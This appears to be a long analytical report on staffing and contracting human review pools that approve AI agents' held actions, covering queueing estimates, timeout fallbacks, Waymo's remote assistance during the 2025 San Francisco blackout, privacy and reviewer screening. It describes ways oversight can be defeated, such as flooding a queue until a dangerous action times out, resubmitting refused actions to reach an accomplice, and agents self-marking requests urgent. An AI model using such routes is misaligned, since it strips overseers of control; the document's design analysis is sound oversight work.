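Sharing also works only if the companies' busy periods are largely independent. If their agents all use the same AI model, an update that makes it more cautious could increase every company's requests on the same day. A 10% rise across all ten companies would bring the load to 88, so a pool of 88 reviewers would have no spare capacity and its queue would keep growing. The invented company on its own, with 13 reviewers, could absorb the same rise and still start 95% of requests on time. The shared pool could do the same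 if it had the 100 reviewers that the workload limit requires.

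## Setting the service guarantee and preparing for surges

With 13 reviewers on duty, the invented company can expect to start 96.7% of its reviews within 60 seconds. If it hires an outside provider instead, it will want a contract that guarantees at least 95%. But a badly written contract could allow 12 hours in which no review starts on time, or reviewers who barely read what they approve.

### What the contract has to specify

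The response time should be measured from when the agent's software sends the request to when a reviewer opens the case. If the clock starts only when the provider assigns the case, a provider with a long queue can still report excellent times. The contract should set a separate limit on the time to the verdict. If review times vary as much as assumed in the Erlang formula, 90% of reviews that average four minutes will finish within about nine, so a provider could realistically promise a verdict within ten minutes on 90% of requests.

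Both sides also have to agree on whether the clock pauses while a reviewer waits for information. If the clock keeps running, reviewers have a reason not to phone a supplier, but if it pauses, a provider that is running late can stop it by asking a needless question.

To raise the share of requests started on time to 99%, the company would need 15 reviewers instead of 13, which adds about $29,000 a month at $20 an hour.

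The measuring period matters just as much. Over a 30-day month, a provider that normally starts 96.7% of requests on time could start none on time for 12 hours and still finish above 95%. Measuring every hour separately would prevent this, but then seven late starts in an hour with 120 requests would break the guarantee, and even a well-staffed provider will sometimes have that many by chance. The company could keep the monthly target and add a minimum for any single hour, such as 70%, along with a maximum wait.

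Providers will probably want to exclude unusual demand from the guarantee, for example anything above 150 requests an hour, which is reasonable because nobody can staff for unlimited demand. But the exclusion suspends the guarantee just when many agents may be going wrong at once. The contract should therefore state what the provider must still do above that limit, such as starting the most urgent requests on time and reporting the queue length.

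The penalty for missing the guarantee has to be larger than the wages the provider would save by understaffing. Suppose the company pays only the reviewers' wages, or $187,200 a month to keep 13 on duty around the clock. A provider that kept 12 on duty would save $14,400 and start only 92.5% of requests on time. If the penalty were a 5% refund, or $9,360, the provider would still save money. A 10% refund would make it cheaper to keep the thirteenth reviewer. The refund should also grow with the number of late starts, because otherwise a provider that has already missed the month's target has no reason to keep trying.

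### Paying for accuracy as well as speed

A guarantee based only on speed rewards hasty approval. If reviewers spent two minutes on each case instead of four, seven of them could start about 96% of requests within a minute. The provider would meet its target with six fewer people and save $86,400 a month. The radiologists who read scans at twice their normal speed missed far more, and this guarantee would not show a similar decline in the reviewers' accuracy.

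Planted tests can measure how accurately reviewers judge actions. The contract could require reviewers to block at least 80% of planted bad actions and no more than 3% of harmless ones, and pay the full fee only in months when they meet both limits and the speed target.

At six planted actions an hour, the company would get 4,320 results a month. If the true catch rate were 80%, the measured rate would usually be within 1.2 percentage points of it, which is precise enough to base payments on. Dividing the tests equally among ten types of action would widen the margin for each type to nearly four points.

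The company should write the tests itself, since a provider could make its own tests easy, but both sides should agree in advance on what counts as a bad action. The tests also need to vary, because reviewers who keep seeing the same fake invoice will learn to recognise that invoice instead of learning to spot fraud. Writing thousands of tests a month by hand isn't practical, so software would have to vary the names, amounts and mistakes.

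### Why reviewers aren't like servers

The original proposal compared reviewers to cloud servers. A cloud provider can add a server in seconds by copying software onto a spare machine. The copy works exactly like the original, and the customer stops paying for it when they shut it down.

Adding a reviewer takes much longer. Driverless-vehicle companies have some experience of this, because they keep people on call to advise their vehicles remotely. Seven of them described these teams in letters to US senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, gives new assistants coursework, shadowing and supervised practice (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). Motional, a robotaxi company, says in its letter that training takes about 60 days.

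Reviewers also need rest. May Mobility, another of the seven, gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. At that rate, the invented company would need about 15 people on shift to keep 13 at their screens, not counting lunch.

A review service can spread its work over several sites, as cloud computing services do. The robotaxi company Zoox can transfer sessions from one centre to another, for example during a fire drill. Spreading the work helps when one site fails, but not when all of them are busy.

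### When nobody answers

Even a provider that meets its target will answer some requests late, so the company has to decide in advance what its agents do when a request reaches its time limit. CrewAI's *A Missing Layer in Agentic Systems?* describes software that lets customers set response-time targets and choose what happens if no one replies. The time limit should be longer than the guaranteed time to start a review. With 13 reviewers, about four requests an hour would reach a 60-second limit, but only about one a day would reach a five-minute limit.

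The right fallback depends on how much harm the action could do, whether someone could undo it, and what the delay costs:

| What the agent does | When this makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | A mistake would be serious and permanent, and delay costs little | Email 5,000 customers about a new feature |
| Cancels the action and does other work | A mistake would be serious, and the request will soon be out of date | Buy stock at a price that expires in ten minutes |
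| Takes a safer action | Both acting and doing nothing could cause serious harm | Disconnect a server that may have been hacked, instead of erasing it |
| Asks a different automated reviewer | A mistake would do moderate harm, and someone could undo it | Refund $200 to the original card |
| Proceeds, and a person checks soon afterwards | A mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, and delay is costly | Reopen a customer's locked support ticket |

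Waiting is the natural choice for most irreversible actions, but an approval can be out of date by the time it arrives. If a reviewer approves a payment three hours late, an employee may already have paid the supplier by hand. The software should therefore check the facts again before the agent acts.

A safer action has to be set up in advance. Aurora designs its trucks to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no assistant responds. Motional's cars come to a safe stop, and the company can send someone to help in person. The invented company's agents might save an email as a draft instead of sending it, or archive a database table instead of deleting it.

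Passing the request to an automated reviewer helps only if that reviewer is different from the company's existing one, which has already declined to clear the action. The second reviewer could be slower and see more of the agent's record.

Letting the agent proceed when a review times out is the hardest fallback to justify. If the company is willing to allow an action after five minutes without a response, it probably didn't need to hold that action for review. An attacker could also flood the queue with harmless requests until a dangerous one timed out. No irreversible action should go ahead by default.

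### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo's robotaxi service has the basic features of the proposed review service, including a shared pool of people who answer requests from machines. In February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one assistant for every 43 cars.

When a car's software encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request to the pool, and a free assistant with the right certification answers it. The assistants don't steer the cars or watch them continuously. Some tasks are as simple as checking whether a car is empty or clean, while others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle. A more senior team deals with collisions, the police and towing. Waymo wrote to Markey that the car can reject advice and that it resolves most of its questions itself before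 anyone replies.

About half the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. The senior team is entirely in the United States. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds between a car and a centre abroad. These figures exclude the time a request waits for an assistant and the time the assistant spends on it. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but doesn't give a number.

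Waymo judges its assistants on correctness as well as speed, and immediately withdraws the certification of any who make a mistake. Its cars can also reject bad advice, but these safeguards don't stop every error. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

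Markey asked how often people help the vehicles, and all seven companies refused to say. Waymo also declined to disclose its internal manuals, its rules on the ratio of assistants to cars, and details of any incidents that remote assistance had contributed to, arguing that competitors could use the information. Outsiders can't work out whether 70 assistants are enough without knowing how many requests come in each hour and how long each one takes on average.

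Markey's office was especially worried about Waymo's use of staff abroad and about signal delays, which averaged 100 to 300 milliseconds at the companies that gave figures. Markey later asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. A tenth of a second could matter to someone steering a car remotely, but in December 2025 Waymo's cars waited for minutes because the remote assistants had too many requests.

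### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation contributed to a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it's safe to go, and wait for an answer before moving.

Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They performed well for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

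The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of these stops, and that ordinary traffic caused some of them. Some accounts, including one by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), wrongly give 1,593 as the number of stalled cars. The cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

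These percentages understate how badly the evening went for the city's emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters at two fires and blocked public transport in seven reported incidents, holding up one vehicle for 41 minutes.

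The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was higher, because its staff were too busy to report everything. It acknowledges it can't fully separate the harm the cars caused from the harm caused by the power cut.

The backlog doesn't explain all of this. A Waymo was in the firefighters' way at the substation at about 2:20 pm, well before requests surged. The hotline had also failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

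Waymo was slow to release the details. At a meeting with the regulator in January, it mentioned only a "small number of instances" of its cars obstructing first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It disclosed the number of stops three weeks later. At a city hearing on 2 March, it apologised and said that the surge had delayed both hotline answers and replies to the cars. But it wouldn't say how long the cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. One of its managers also couldn't say how many extra staff it had hired for surges, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

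Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Its main remedy was a software change that lets it mark an area as blacked out, which gives every car there the context to handle dark traffic lights with fewer requests. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the hearing that in a regional power cut the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark lights.

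### Requests with a common cause

Waymo plans its staffing by city, time of day and expected mileage. Forecasts like these work only when cars need help for unrelated reasons. During a power cut, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at once, and each car that gets help may need it again at another unlit traffic light a few streets later.

If about 70 assistants were on duty that evening too, and all 829 cars had asked at once, each assistant would have had about 12 cars to answer. This assumes every assistant was free and qualified. At ten seconds per answer, the last cars would have waited about two minutes.

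The invented company could easily have a similar surge. Suppose a bank changes the format of its account numbers, and the automated reviewer starts holding every payment to that bank. Requests jump from 120 an hour to 600 and stay there for half an hour, until someone fixes the software. In that time, 300 requests arrive and 13 reviewers complete about 98. The queue then takes two hours and 40 minutes to clear, so the delays last more than three hours in total.

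The company could respond in several ways. These estimates ignore planted tests and random variation:

| Response | Longest queue | Queue clears, counting from the start of the surge |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 200 requests | After 3 hours and 10 minutes |
| 27 reserve reviewers join after 10 minutes | 68 | After 38 minutes |
| Reviewers take urgent requests first | About 200 | After 3 hours and 10 minutes, but urgent requests start quickly |
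| One reviewer finds the cause in 10 minutes and settles all the identical requests | 70 | After 21 minutes |
| Agents hold back most of the affected payments after 5 minutes | 34 | After 42 minutes |

Reserve staff work well but are expensive. Keeping 27 extra people at their screens would cost about $389,000 a month at $20 an hour, more than twice the cost of the regular reviewers. Training employees in other departments and calling them in when needed would be cheaper, but they would have to review often enough to stay in practice. Waymo says it can call on more than 100 of its own experts at any hour during a major incident. Jain also told the hearing that Waymo's systems can add assistants as demand rises, but on the night of the blackout they didn't add enough to prevent the backlog.

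With a priority queue, reviewers handle the most important requests first, though the total work stays the same. If a tenth of the company's requests during the surge were urgent, those would wait about 27 seconds on average, and the others would wait longer than before. The company's software should decide what is urgent, because an agent that could set its own priority might mark everything urgent.

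The right order isn't always obvious. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some stalled Waymos were blocking others, so freeing them in the wrong order might achieve little. Smith also speculates that poor handling of excess requests could have made the delays longer than a shortage of assistants alone would have. At the invented company, a payment that several other tasks depend on is like a stalled car blocking others. The company's software should also remove requests that agents no longer need answered, so that reviewers don't waste time on them.

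Waymo has since introduced a form of triage. The hotline's failure also suggests giving people who report emergencies a separate line with its own staff, so that routine requests can't delay them.

Giving one answer to many identical requests is the quickest remedy in the table, and it's essentially what Waymo's software change does. But a wrong answer then affects every request. If the assistant's mistake about the school bus had gone to a whole fleet, many cars might have repeated it. An attacker could also hide a fraudulent payment among the harmless ones. If reviewers checked a random 20 of 200 held payments and found nothing wrong, as many as 26 of the others could plausibly be bad. The company should use the single answer only for the shared question of whether the bank's new format is genuine, and still have a person review any payment that is large or goes to a new supplier. The answer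 should also expire, as Waymo's blackout marking should when the power returns.

Slowing the agents keeps the queue shortest. In the example, it means postponing about 190 payments, most of which can wait half an hour. Zoox similarly makes fewer robotaxis available when its assistants are too busy. The slowdown has to start early, though. Waymo suspended its service nearly an hour after requests surged, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, because cars already on the road still had to park or get home. Most software agents are easier to stop because they can pause without blocking emergency vehicles.

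The invented company should probably slow its agents automatically when the queue passes a set length, say 26 requests, which is eight minutes' work for 13 people. Meanwhile, one reviewer can look for a common cause while the others take urgent cases. If nobody finds a cause within about ten minutes, the company can call in the reserves. It should also rehearse this response, which it could do by sending its reviewers 600 simulated requests in an hour. SFMTA has asked regulators to require similar preparation from robotaxi companies, which would have to write emergency plans in proportion to fleet size and test them with the city.

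### Response times set by law

Since 1 July 2026, California has required robotaxi companies to have enough staff to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. Companies must also clear their vehicles from an emergency zone within two minutes of an order to leave, as KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports. A federal bill proposed in July would require a live 24-hour hotline and set the same two-minute limit nationally, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026).

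As the committee describes it, the 30-second rule has no percentile, so a robotaxi company apparently has to answer every call on time, whereas the invented company may answer one request in 20 late. No pool of reasonable size can guarantee that every call is answered on time when calls arrive at random, and a disaster makes it even harder. The rule also covers only the time until someone answers. The two-minute limit comes closer to guaranteeing a result, because it requires the vehicles to be gone by then.

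Before the new regulations, the state's motor vehicle department could penalize a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, and it rarely did either. It can now reduce the number of cars a company runs, the area they cover or their hours. Running fewer cars is also a practical remedy for a company that can't answer its calls, since fewer cars should generate fewer calls.

The EU's regulation on terrorist content online, which has applied since 2022, gives websites one hour to remove or block material after they receive an order from a national authority. If the order contains an obvious error or too little information, the website can ask for clarification, and the hour starts when it gets an answer instead. Systematic or persistent failures can lead to fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover.

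Companies seem to have met the EU's deadline more easily. The European Commission reported in 2024 that most of the several hundred orders sent by then had led to quick removal. But the authority has already judged the material before it sends an order, so the website's staff only have to find it and take it down. Someone reviewing an agent's payment also has to judge whether it should go through.

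California's record is harder to assess. Calls during the blackout lasted five minutes on average, but that was before the 30-second rule took effect. In July 2026, the federal regulator NHTSA described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, including by blocking ambulances. That month, several Waymos ran out of battery in San Francisco's Fourth of July traffic, according to KQED's *'Waymo' Coordination Needed* (2026). Neither report measures how quickly companies answer the phone. California now requires reports on immobilised vehicles, including how long each one was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, but the committee's list doesn't include how long the caller spent on hold.

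## Protecting private data and screening reviewers

Every reviewer the invented company calls in to share a review or clear a backlog can see what the agent was working on. To judge a refund, a reviewer may need the customer's messages and order history. Judging a database command may require opening customer records, and judging a software change requires reading source code. The log of an agent's commands may also contain passwords the agent typed. The company can change a leaked password within minutes, but it has no similar fix for a customer's leaked medical history.

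At 120 held actions an hour, reviewers open 2,880 cases a day. If the company split every case into four parts and had three people read each part, reviewers would open 34,560 parts a day.

### Smaller pieces, more readers

Splitting a case among several reviewers limits what each one learns, but makes it more likely that at least one of them is dishonest. If one reviewer in 100 would misuse what they see, the chance that a case reaches such a person is 1% with one reviewer, 3.9% with four, and 11.4% with 12.

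When four readers each see a quarter of the case, dishonest reviewers see as much material on average as they would without splitting. With 12 readers, they see three times as much. Whether splitting protects anyone therefore depends on what the case contains. A quarter of a customer's emails may be useless to a thief, but one part can contain a whole password. A shared fact sheet helps reviewers notice harm that spans several parts, but it also shows the same facts to every reader.

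Pieces of information that are harmless alone can also become harmful when combined. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2014), in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems*, give the example that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together identify 87% of people in the United States. Reviewers working together, or one person with several accounts, could rebuild a case in the same way.

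*CrowdMask* (Kaur, Gordon and colleagues, 2017) tested how well splitting a photo into pieces hides a face. Online workers who saw a whole face could pick the same person out of six photos about 60% of the time. Workers who saw a third of the face did so 13% of the time, which is no better than guessing. But pieces can become too small to judge. Everyone recognised a fifth of a face as part of a face, but only 40% recognised a tenth. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only three digits of an account number can't tell whether the account is the right one.

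### Redacting a payment

The company could instead hide private details from everyone, but reviewers may need some of those details to spot a fraud. Suppose an agent proposes paying $9,000 to a regular supplier, Harlow Print, after receiving new bank details by email. The email is fake, and its sender's address has a hyphen that the supplier's real address lacks.

| Before redaction | With every private detail hidden | With comparisons added |
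|---|---|---|
| Harlow Print | [supplier] | Supplier A, paid 14 times before |
| $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000, within the usual range |
| Full account number | [account] | Not the account used for the last 14 payments |
| Email from Harlow's accounts clerk, with name and address | [email] | Email asks for a new account; the address differs from the one on file by one hyphen |
| Clerk's phone number | [phone] | Button that calls the number on file |

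With every private detail hidden, the reviewer sees an ordinary-sized payment and has no reason to refuse it. The last column hides the same names and numbers but keeps the relationships between them, so the reviewer can see that something is wrong and phone the supplier.

The software has to make these comparisons before the case opens, and it may leave out the one that matters. Reviewers therefore need a way to reveal a hidden detail by giving a reason, which the software records. If they have to do this in most cases, the company is hiding the wrong details.

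CrowdMask provides some evidence that redaction should be fitted to the task. Kaur and colleagues had workers hide private details in photos so that other people could use them safely. Workers who received only examples of what to hide covered more than half of the image in five of six runs. Workers did best when they also had examples of what to leave visible and knew what the photo was for. Human redaction would be too slow for most blocking reviews, but the company can give its redaction software the same information.

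Automatic redaction also misses some private information. In a sample of photos taken by blind users of VizWiz, a face detector flagged only 47 of the 126 that contained a face. Detectors have improved since 2017, but OpenAI still warns that its Privacy Filter, which removes personal information from text, can hide too much or too little when it has little context, especially in short passages. The invented company should therefore redact a whole case before dividing it, because each part gives the software less context.

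### Private material that outsourced workers saw

OpenAI uses a version of that filter on real ChatGPT conversations before contractors read them. *Inside 'Project Lily'*, a 404 Media investigation (Cox, 2026), reports that hundreds of contractors rate and criticise the chatbot's answers. They don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier conversations, which may include where the person lives. OpenAI acknowledges that sensitive details can get past the filter. 404 Media also saw several real prompts, so some users' words reached people other than the contractors.

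In February 2026, workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, told two Swedish newspapers that they had labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses showing people having sex, undressing and handling bank details. The workers said automatic blurring often failed and left faces and bank cards visible, according to Outlook India's *Meta AI Glasses Showed Sensitive Bank Details, Naked People, Porn To Workers*. Some talked to reporters despite strict non-disclosure agreements.

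Meta then cancelled the contract, and 1,108 workers received six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. British and Kenyan regulators opened investigations. Fortune (2026) reports that lawyers suing Meta have since extended their complaint to cover bystanders the glasses filmed. The invented company's reviewers would also see data about people who never chose to deal with its agents, such as Harlow's accounts clerk.

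These contractors were helping to train AI systems, not approving agents' actions, and neither investigation describes a worker stealing anything. The people affected objected to strangers seeing the material at all. Even crowd workers dislike other workers seeing their own data. *A Tale of Two Communities* (Pei, Likhtenshteyn and Yue, 2023) surveyed 102 Mechanical Turk workers about typing up receipts that people had scanned with phone apps. Of these, 44% handled receipts with sensitive information at least once a month, but only 12% were comfortable with other workers doing the same with theirs.

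A company that hires an outside provider must still inform people about who will see their data. The EU's top court ruled in 2025 that this duty lies with the company that collects the data (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*).

### Careless, dishonest and impersonated reviewers

Planting bad actions as tests can expose a careless reviewer, who will approve many of them. The tests are much less useful against a dishonest reviewer, who can pass them all and then approve a single payment sent by an accomplice.

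Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar tested how easily someone could recruit dishonest workers. They posed as two clients on Mechanical Turk, one of whom paid workers five cents to do the other's task and report what it contained. When the task showed an obviously fake credit card, 62% returned with the details. When the card looked real, 33% did. In a second experiment, 28% followed the first client's instruction to type a plainly wrong answer into the second client's task. The workers didn't know that the researchers were behind both clients or that the realistic card was fake. Vetted reviewers with a steady income to lose would presumably be harder to recruit, though a $9,000 payment would justify a bigger bribe.

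In the Chorus chat service, workers misbehaved without anyone paying them to. Huang and colleagues found two cases of abuse or deliberately useless answers. One worker answered a question about backing up a database with a comedy video and then an insult, and another mocked an academic's job prospects. Other workers pried, including one who falsely told a user that the service had to verify the user's real name. Some flooded the system, including one who posted the letter "a" 50 times on the board where workers kept important facts.

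All of them had passed a tutorial, which tested whether they could do the job but not how they would behave. Voting usually stopped bad messages from reaching users, but the system skipped the vote when only one or two workers were present. The invented company could easily face the same choice at night, when two of its three reviewers may be busy. If an action needs two approvals, it should wait for the second reviewer. The fact board had no vote. A review service should also check the notes it keeps about clients, because one false note could mislead every later reviewer.

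Impersonation can make a vote unreliable even when enough accounts take part. A reviewer may lend a verified account to a relative, or one person may run three accounts and outvote everyone else. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found that 41% of their Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together or were the same person. None of their participants from Prolific, a research recruitment platform, had such addresses.

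### Reviewers who ask a chatbot

The largest direct measurement suggests that crowd workers rarely use AI. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of their 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies. They used an AI model to find chats that took place during a study and supplied part of an answer. These chats appeared in 1% of submissions, although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT this way at least once. 5% of workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions, but even they used ChatGPT on about one submission in 18, judging from the published totals.

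The true rate could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. It could also be lower across Prolific, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. The estimate of up to 46% on Mechanical Turk came from a single task, summarising text, for which a chatbot is unusually useful.

Two findings by Sehgal and colleagues are worrying for a review service. Workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks, and a review is longer and better paid than many surveys. Workers also risked little by using it, because clients paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions clearly banned AI.

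In 2025, Xu and Malkin compared Prolific and Mechanical Turk using a five-minute survey about drones. They flagged people who copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. By this measure, 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 84% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk were suspected but not proven AI users. The flagged people took no less time than the others, so a company can't find them by looking for fast work. Yet in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 28 of the 44 researchers who reported AI-written answers had treated unusually fast work as a sign of AI use.

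Some accounts may be run by AI agents instead of people. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected automated respondents in 11 to 16% of cases on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on the other platforms. But Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that 6 to 41% of participants failed their AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people they tested in person. The two teams used different tests, and inattentive people may also fail them, so the invented company can't infer much about its own reviewers from either range.

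AI-generated answers are especially hard to detect when the answer is a click. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents each complete a survey 40 times. No single check reliably caught all nine. The agents' written answers differed from people's far more than their ratings or timing did, but a reviewer who only clicks "approve" leaves no writing to examine.

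A company that pays three people for their opinions gets only one opinion if they all follow the same chatbot. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI models, allows for this by treating agreement as a possible sign of shared bias as well as of a correct answer. The chatbot may also miss the problems that the company's automated reviewer missed, which are the ones an independent person would help most to catch.

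Reviewers who use the chatbot only for advice may still lose some independence. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 crowd workers on labelling tasks that had several reasonable answers. Workers who saw AI suggestions adopted them often enough to change the overall results. They were no faster, but felt more confident.

Pasting a case into a chatbot also sends the customer's data to another company. If AI help improves verdicts, the invented company should provide an approved tool inside the review software, where it controls the data and knows which reviewers used the tool.

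### What the safeguards cost in speed

Even a small delay in every review makes the company's response-time target harder to meet. If safeguards added 15 seconds to each four-minute review, the 13 reviewers would start about 94% of requests within a minute, down from 96.7% and just below the target.

**Identity checks** take place before a reviewer joins, so they slow recruitment but not individual reviews. A provider that has to verify documents can't replace a missing reviewer within seconds. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says the company verifies identity, runs more than 50 other checks and refunds twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an AI agent. But Prolific's workers still sometimes use ChatGPT, which identity checks don't prevent.

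Repeating the check at each login would make it harder to lend an account, but it would take a few seconds per shift and reduce the reviewer's privacy. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about tracking and biometric checks on Outlier, a platform where freelancers train AI systems. Scale AI, which owns Outlier, rejects the complaints, and regulators have not established wrongdoing, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026).

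**Vetted panels** are slower, mainly because they are smaller and fewer people are free at any moment, but they seem to be worth the delay. Gordon and colleagues found that panels run directly by one company gave better answers than marketplaces that combine many sources, and cost less per usable answer. This difference in quality was several times larger than the effect of AI use.

**View-only access** lets reviewers read a case without copying or downloading it. They give a verdict and the company's software carries it out, so they never need a password. Reviewers who need to look up an account number have to retype it, which slows them down unless the software has a built-in search. View-only access also doesn't stop someone from photographing the screen. Xu and Malkin suggest locked-down browsers like those some universities use for exams. When they only disabled copying and pasting for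 51 Mechanical Turk workers, 29% gave low-quality answers, and 14% appeared to have tampered with the survey's tracking code.

**Random assignment** makes it harder for an attacker to reach an accomplice. If one of 13 reviewers is an accomplice, a fraudulent payment has about an 8% chance of reaching that person. The chance rises to 65% if the attacker can submit the payment 13 times, so the software should detect when a refused action is resubmitted. If the accomplice is one of three reviewers on duty at night, a single attempt has a one-in-three chance. Choosing reviewers at random takes no extra time, but they get to know each client less well and may need longer to understand a case.

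The company can also use its planted tests, which already take 24 minutes of reviewers' time an hour, to look for leaks. A test could include an invented customer whose email address appears nowhere else, with a different address for each reviewer. A message to one of these addresses would show who had probably leaked it. Hidden instructions that only software can read might expose a reviewer who is using a chatbot, without slowing honest reviewers. In the experiment by Rilla and colleagues, one such trap caught five of the nine agents every time but never caught the other four, which were all commercial products.

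**Audit logs** record who opened each case, what they revealed and what they decided. Logs add almost no delay, but they help only if somebody reads them. A log that copies the case's contents also becomes another store of private data. Reviewers can point auditors to the right entries. When Chorus gave its workers an email address and a session number to quote, they reported more misbehaving colleagues, and the researchers found problems sooner.

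## Paying and protecting people who wait for work

The invented company can start most reviews within a minute only because some of its reviewers are free when a request arrives. With 13 on duty, each is busy about 62% of the time and waits about 23 minutes of every hour. The company bears the cost of that waiting if it pays by the hour, but the reviewers bear it if they are paid only for finished reviews.

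Suppose each review pays $1.33, or $20 for an hour of continuous reviewing. The company could pay nothing for waiting, or it could add an hourly retainer, either a small one such as the 40 cents considered for Chorus or the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. It could also employ reviewers at $20 an hour. At night, three reviewers share 12 requests an hour, so each is busy only 27% of the time.

| How the company pays | Hourly earnings by day | Hourly earnings at night | Cost of a daytime review |
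|---|---|---|---|
| Per review only | $12.31 | $5.33 | $1.33 |
| Per review, plus 40 cents an hour for waiting | $12.46 | $5.63 | $1.35 |
| Per review, plus $7.25 an hour for waiting | $15.10 | $10.65 | $1.64 |
| Hourly wage | $20.00 | $20.00 | $2.17 |

The small retainer adds only 15 cents to a daytime hour's pay. That might be acceptable if people could do something else while they waited, as most Chorus workers did. But the company's reviewers wait only about two and a half minutes between daytime cases and have to stay near the screen.

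The company could instead raise the rate to $2.17 per review, so that reviewers paid this way also average $20 an hour. It would spend the same as with hourly wages, but the reviewers would carry the risk, since their pay would fall by half if requests did.

Paying only per review also gives the company no reason to keep the pool small. It could put 26 people on call instead of 13, start almost every request immediately and pay no more than before. At $1.33 a review, each reviewer would then earn $6.15 an hour. With hourly wages, doubling the pool would double the company's bill. This seems to me a good reason to make the company pay for waiting time, since the company decides how many people wait.

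### Unpaid hours in crowd work

Crowd workers have long done a lot of unpaid work. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2017) counted 98,202 hours on tasks that workers submitted and 45,778 unpaid hours on tasks that they started but gave back. Almost a third of the recorded time was therefore unpaid, even before counting time spent searching for tasks. Workers spent an average of 17.2 hours on tasks they gave back, but the median was 0.9 hours, so a minority of workers lost most of this time.

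*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites a report that workers spent 18 minutes on unpaid work, such as searching for tasks, for every paid hour. It also cites a study in which counting this "invisible labor" lowered the median wage on Mechanical Turk from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour. A reviewer who is busy 62% of the time and earns nothing for waiting would have about 37 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, roughly double the figure in that report.

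These wage figures predate Mechanical Turk's closure, but the arrangement is still used elsewhere. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), most people who do outsourced data work find it through platforms such as Microworkers and Appen, which treat them as independent providers. Food couriers in France often work on similar terms. Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) cites a survey of about 1,000 couriers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, around a third of the minimum wage.

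### The strain of the job

Waiting can be tiring even when little happens. Ziebertz, van Hooff and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship of On-Call Work with Fatigue*, surveyed 157 Dutch employees who were sometimes on call away from their workplace. Fatigue was related to the stress of having no control over whether a call would come, but not to the number of hours on call or the number of calls. About 31% found this lack of control at least somewhat stressful, and 57.5% felt restricted in what they could do.

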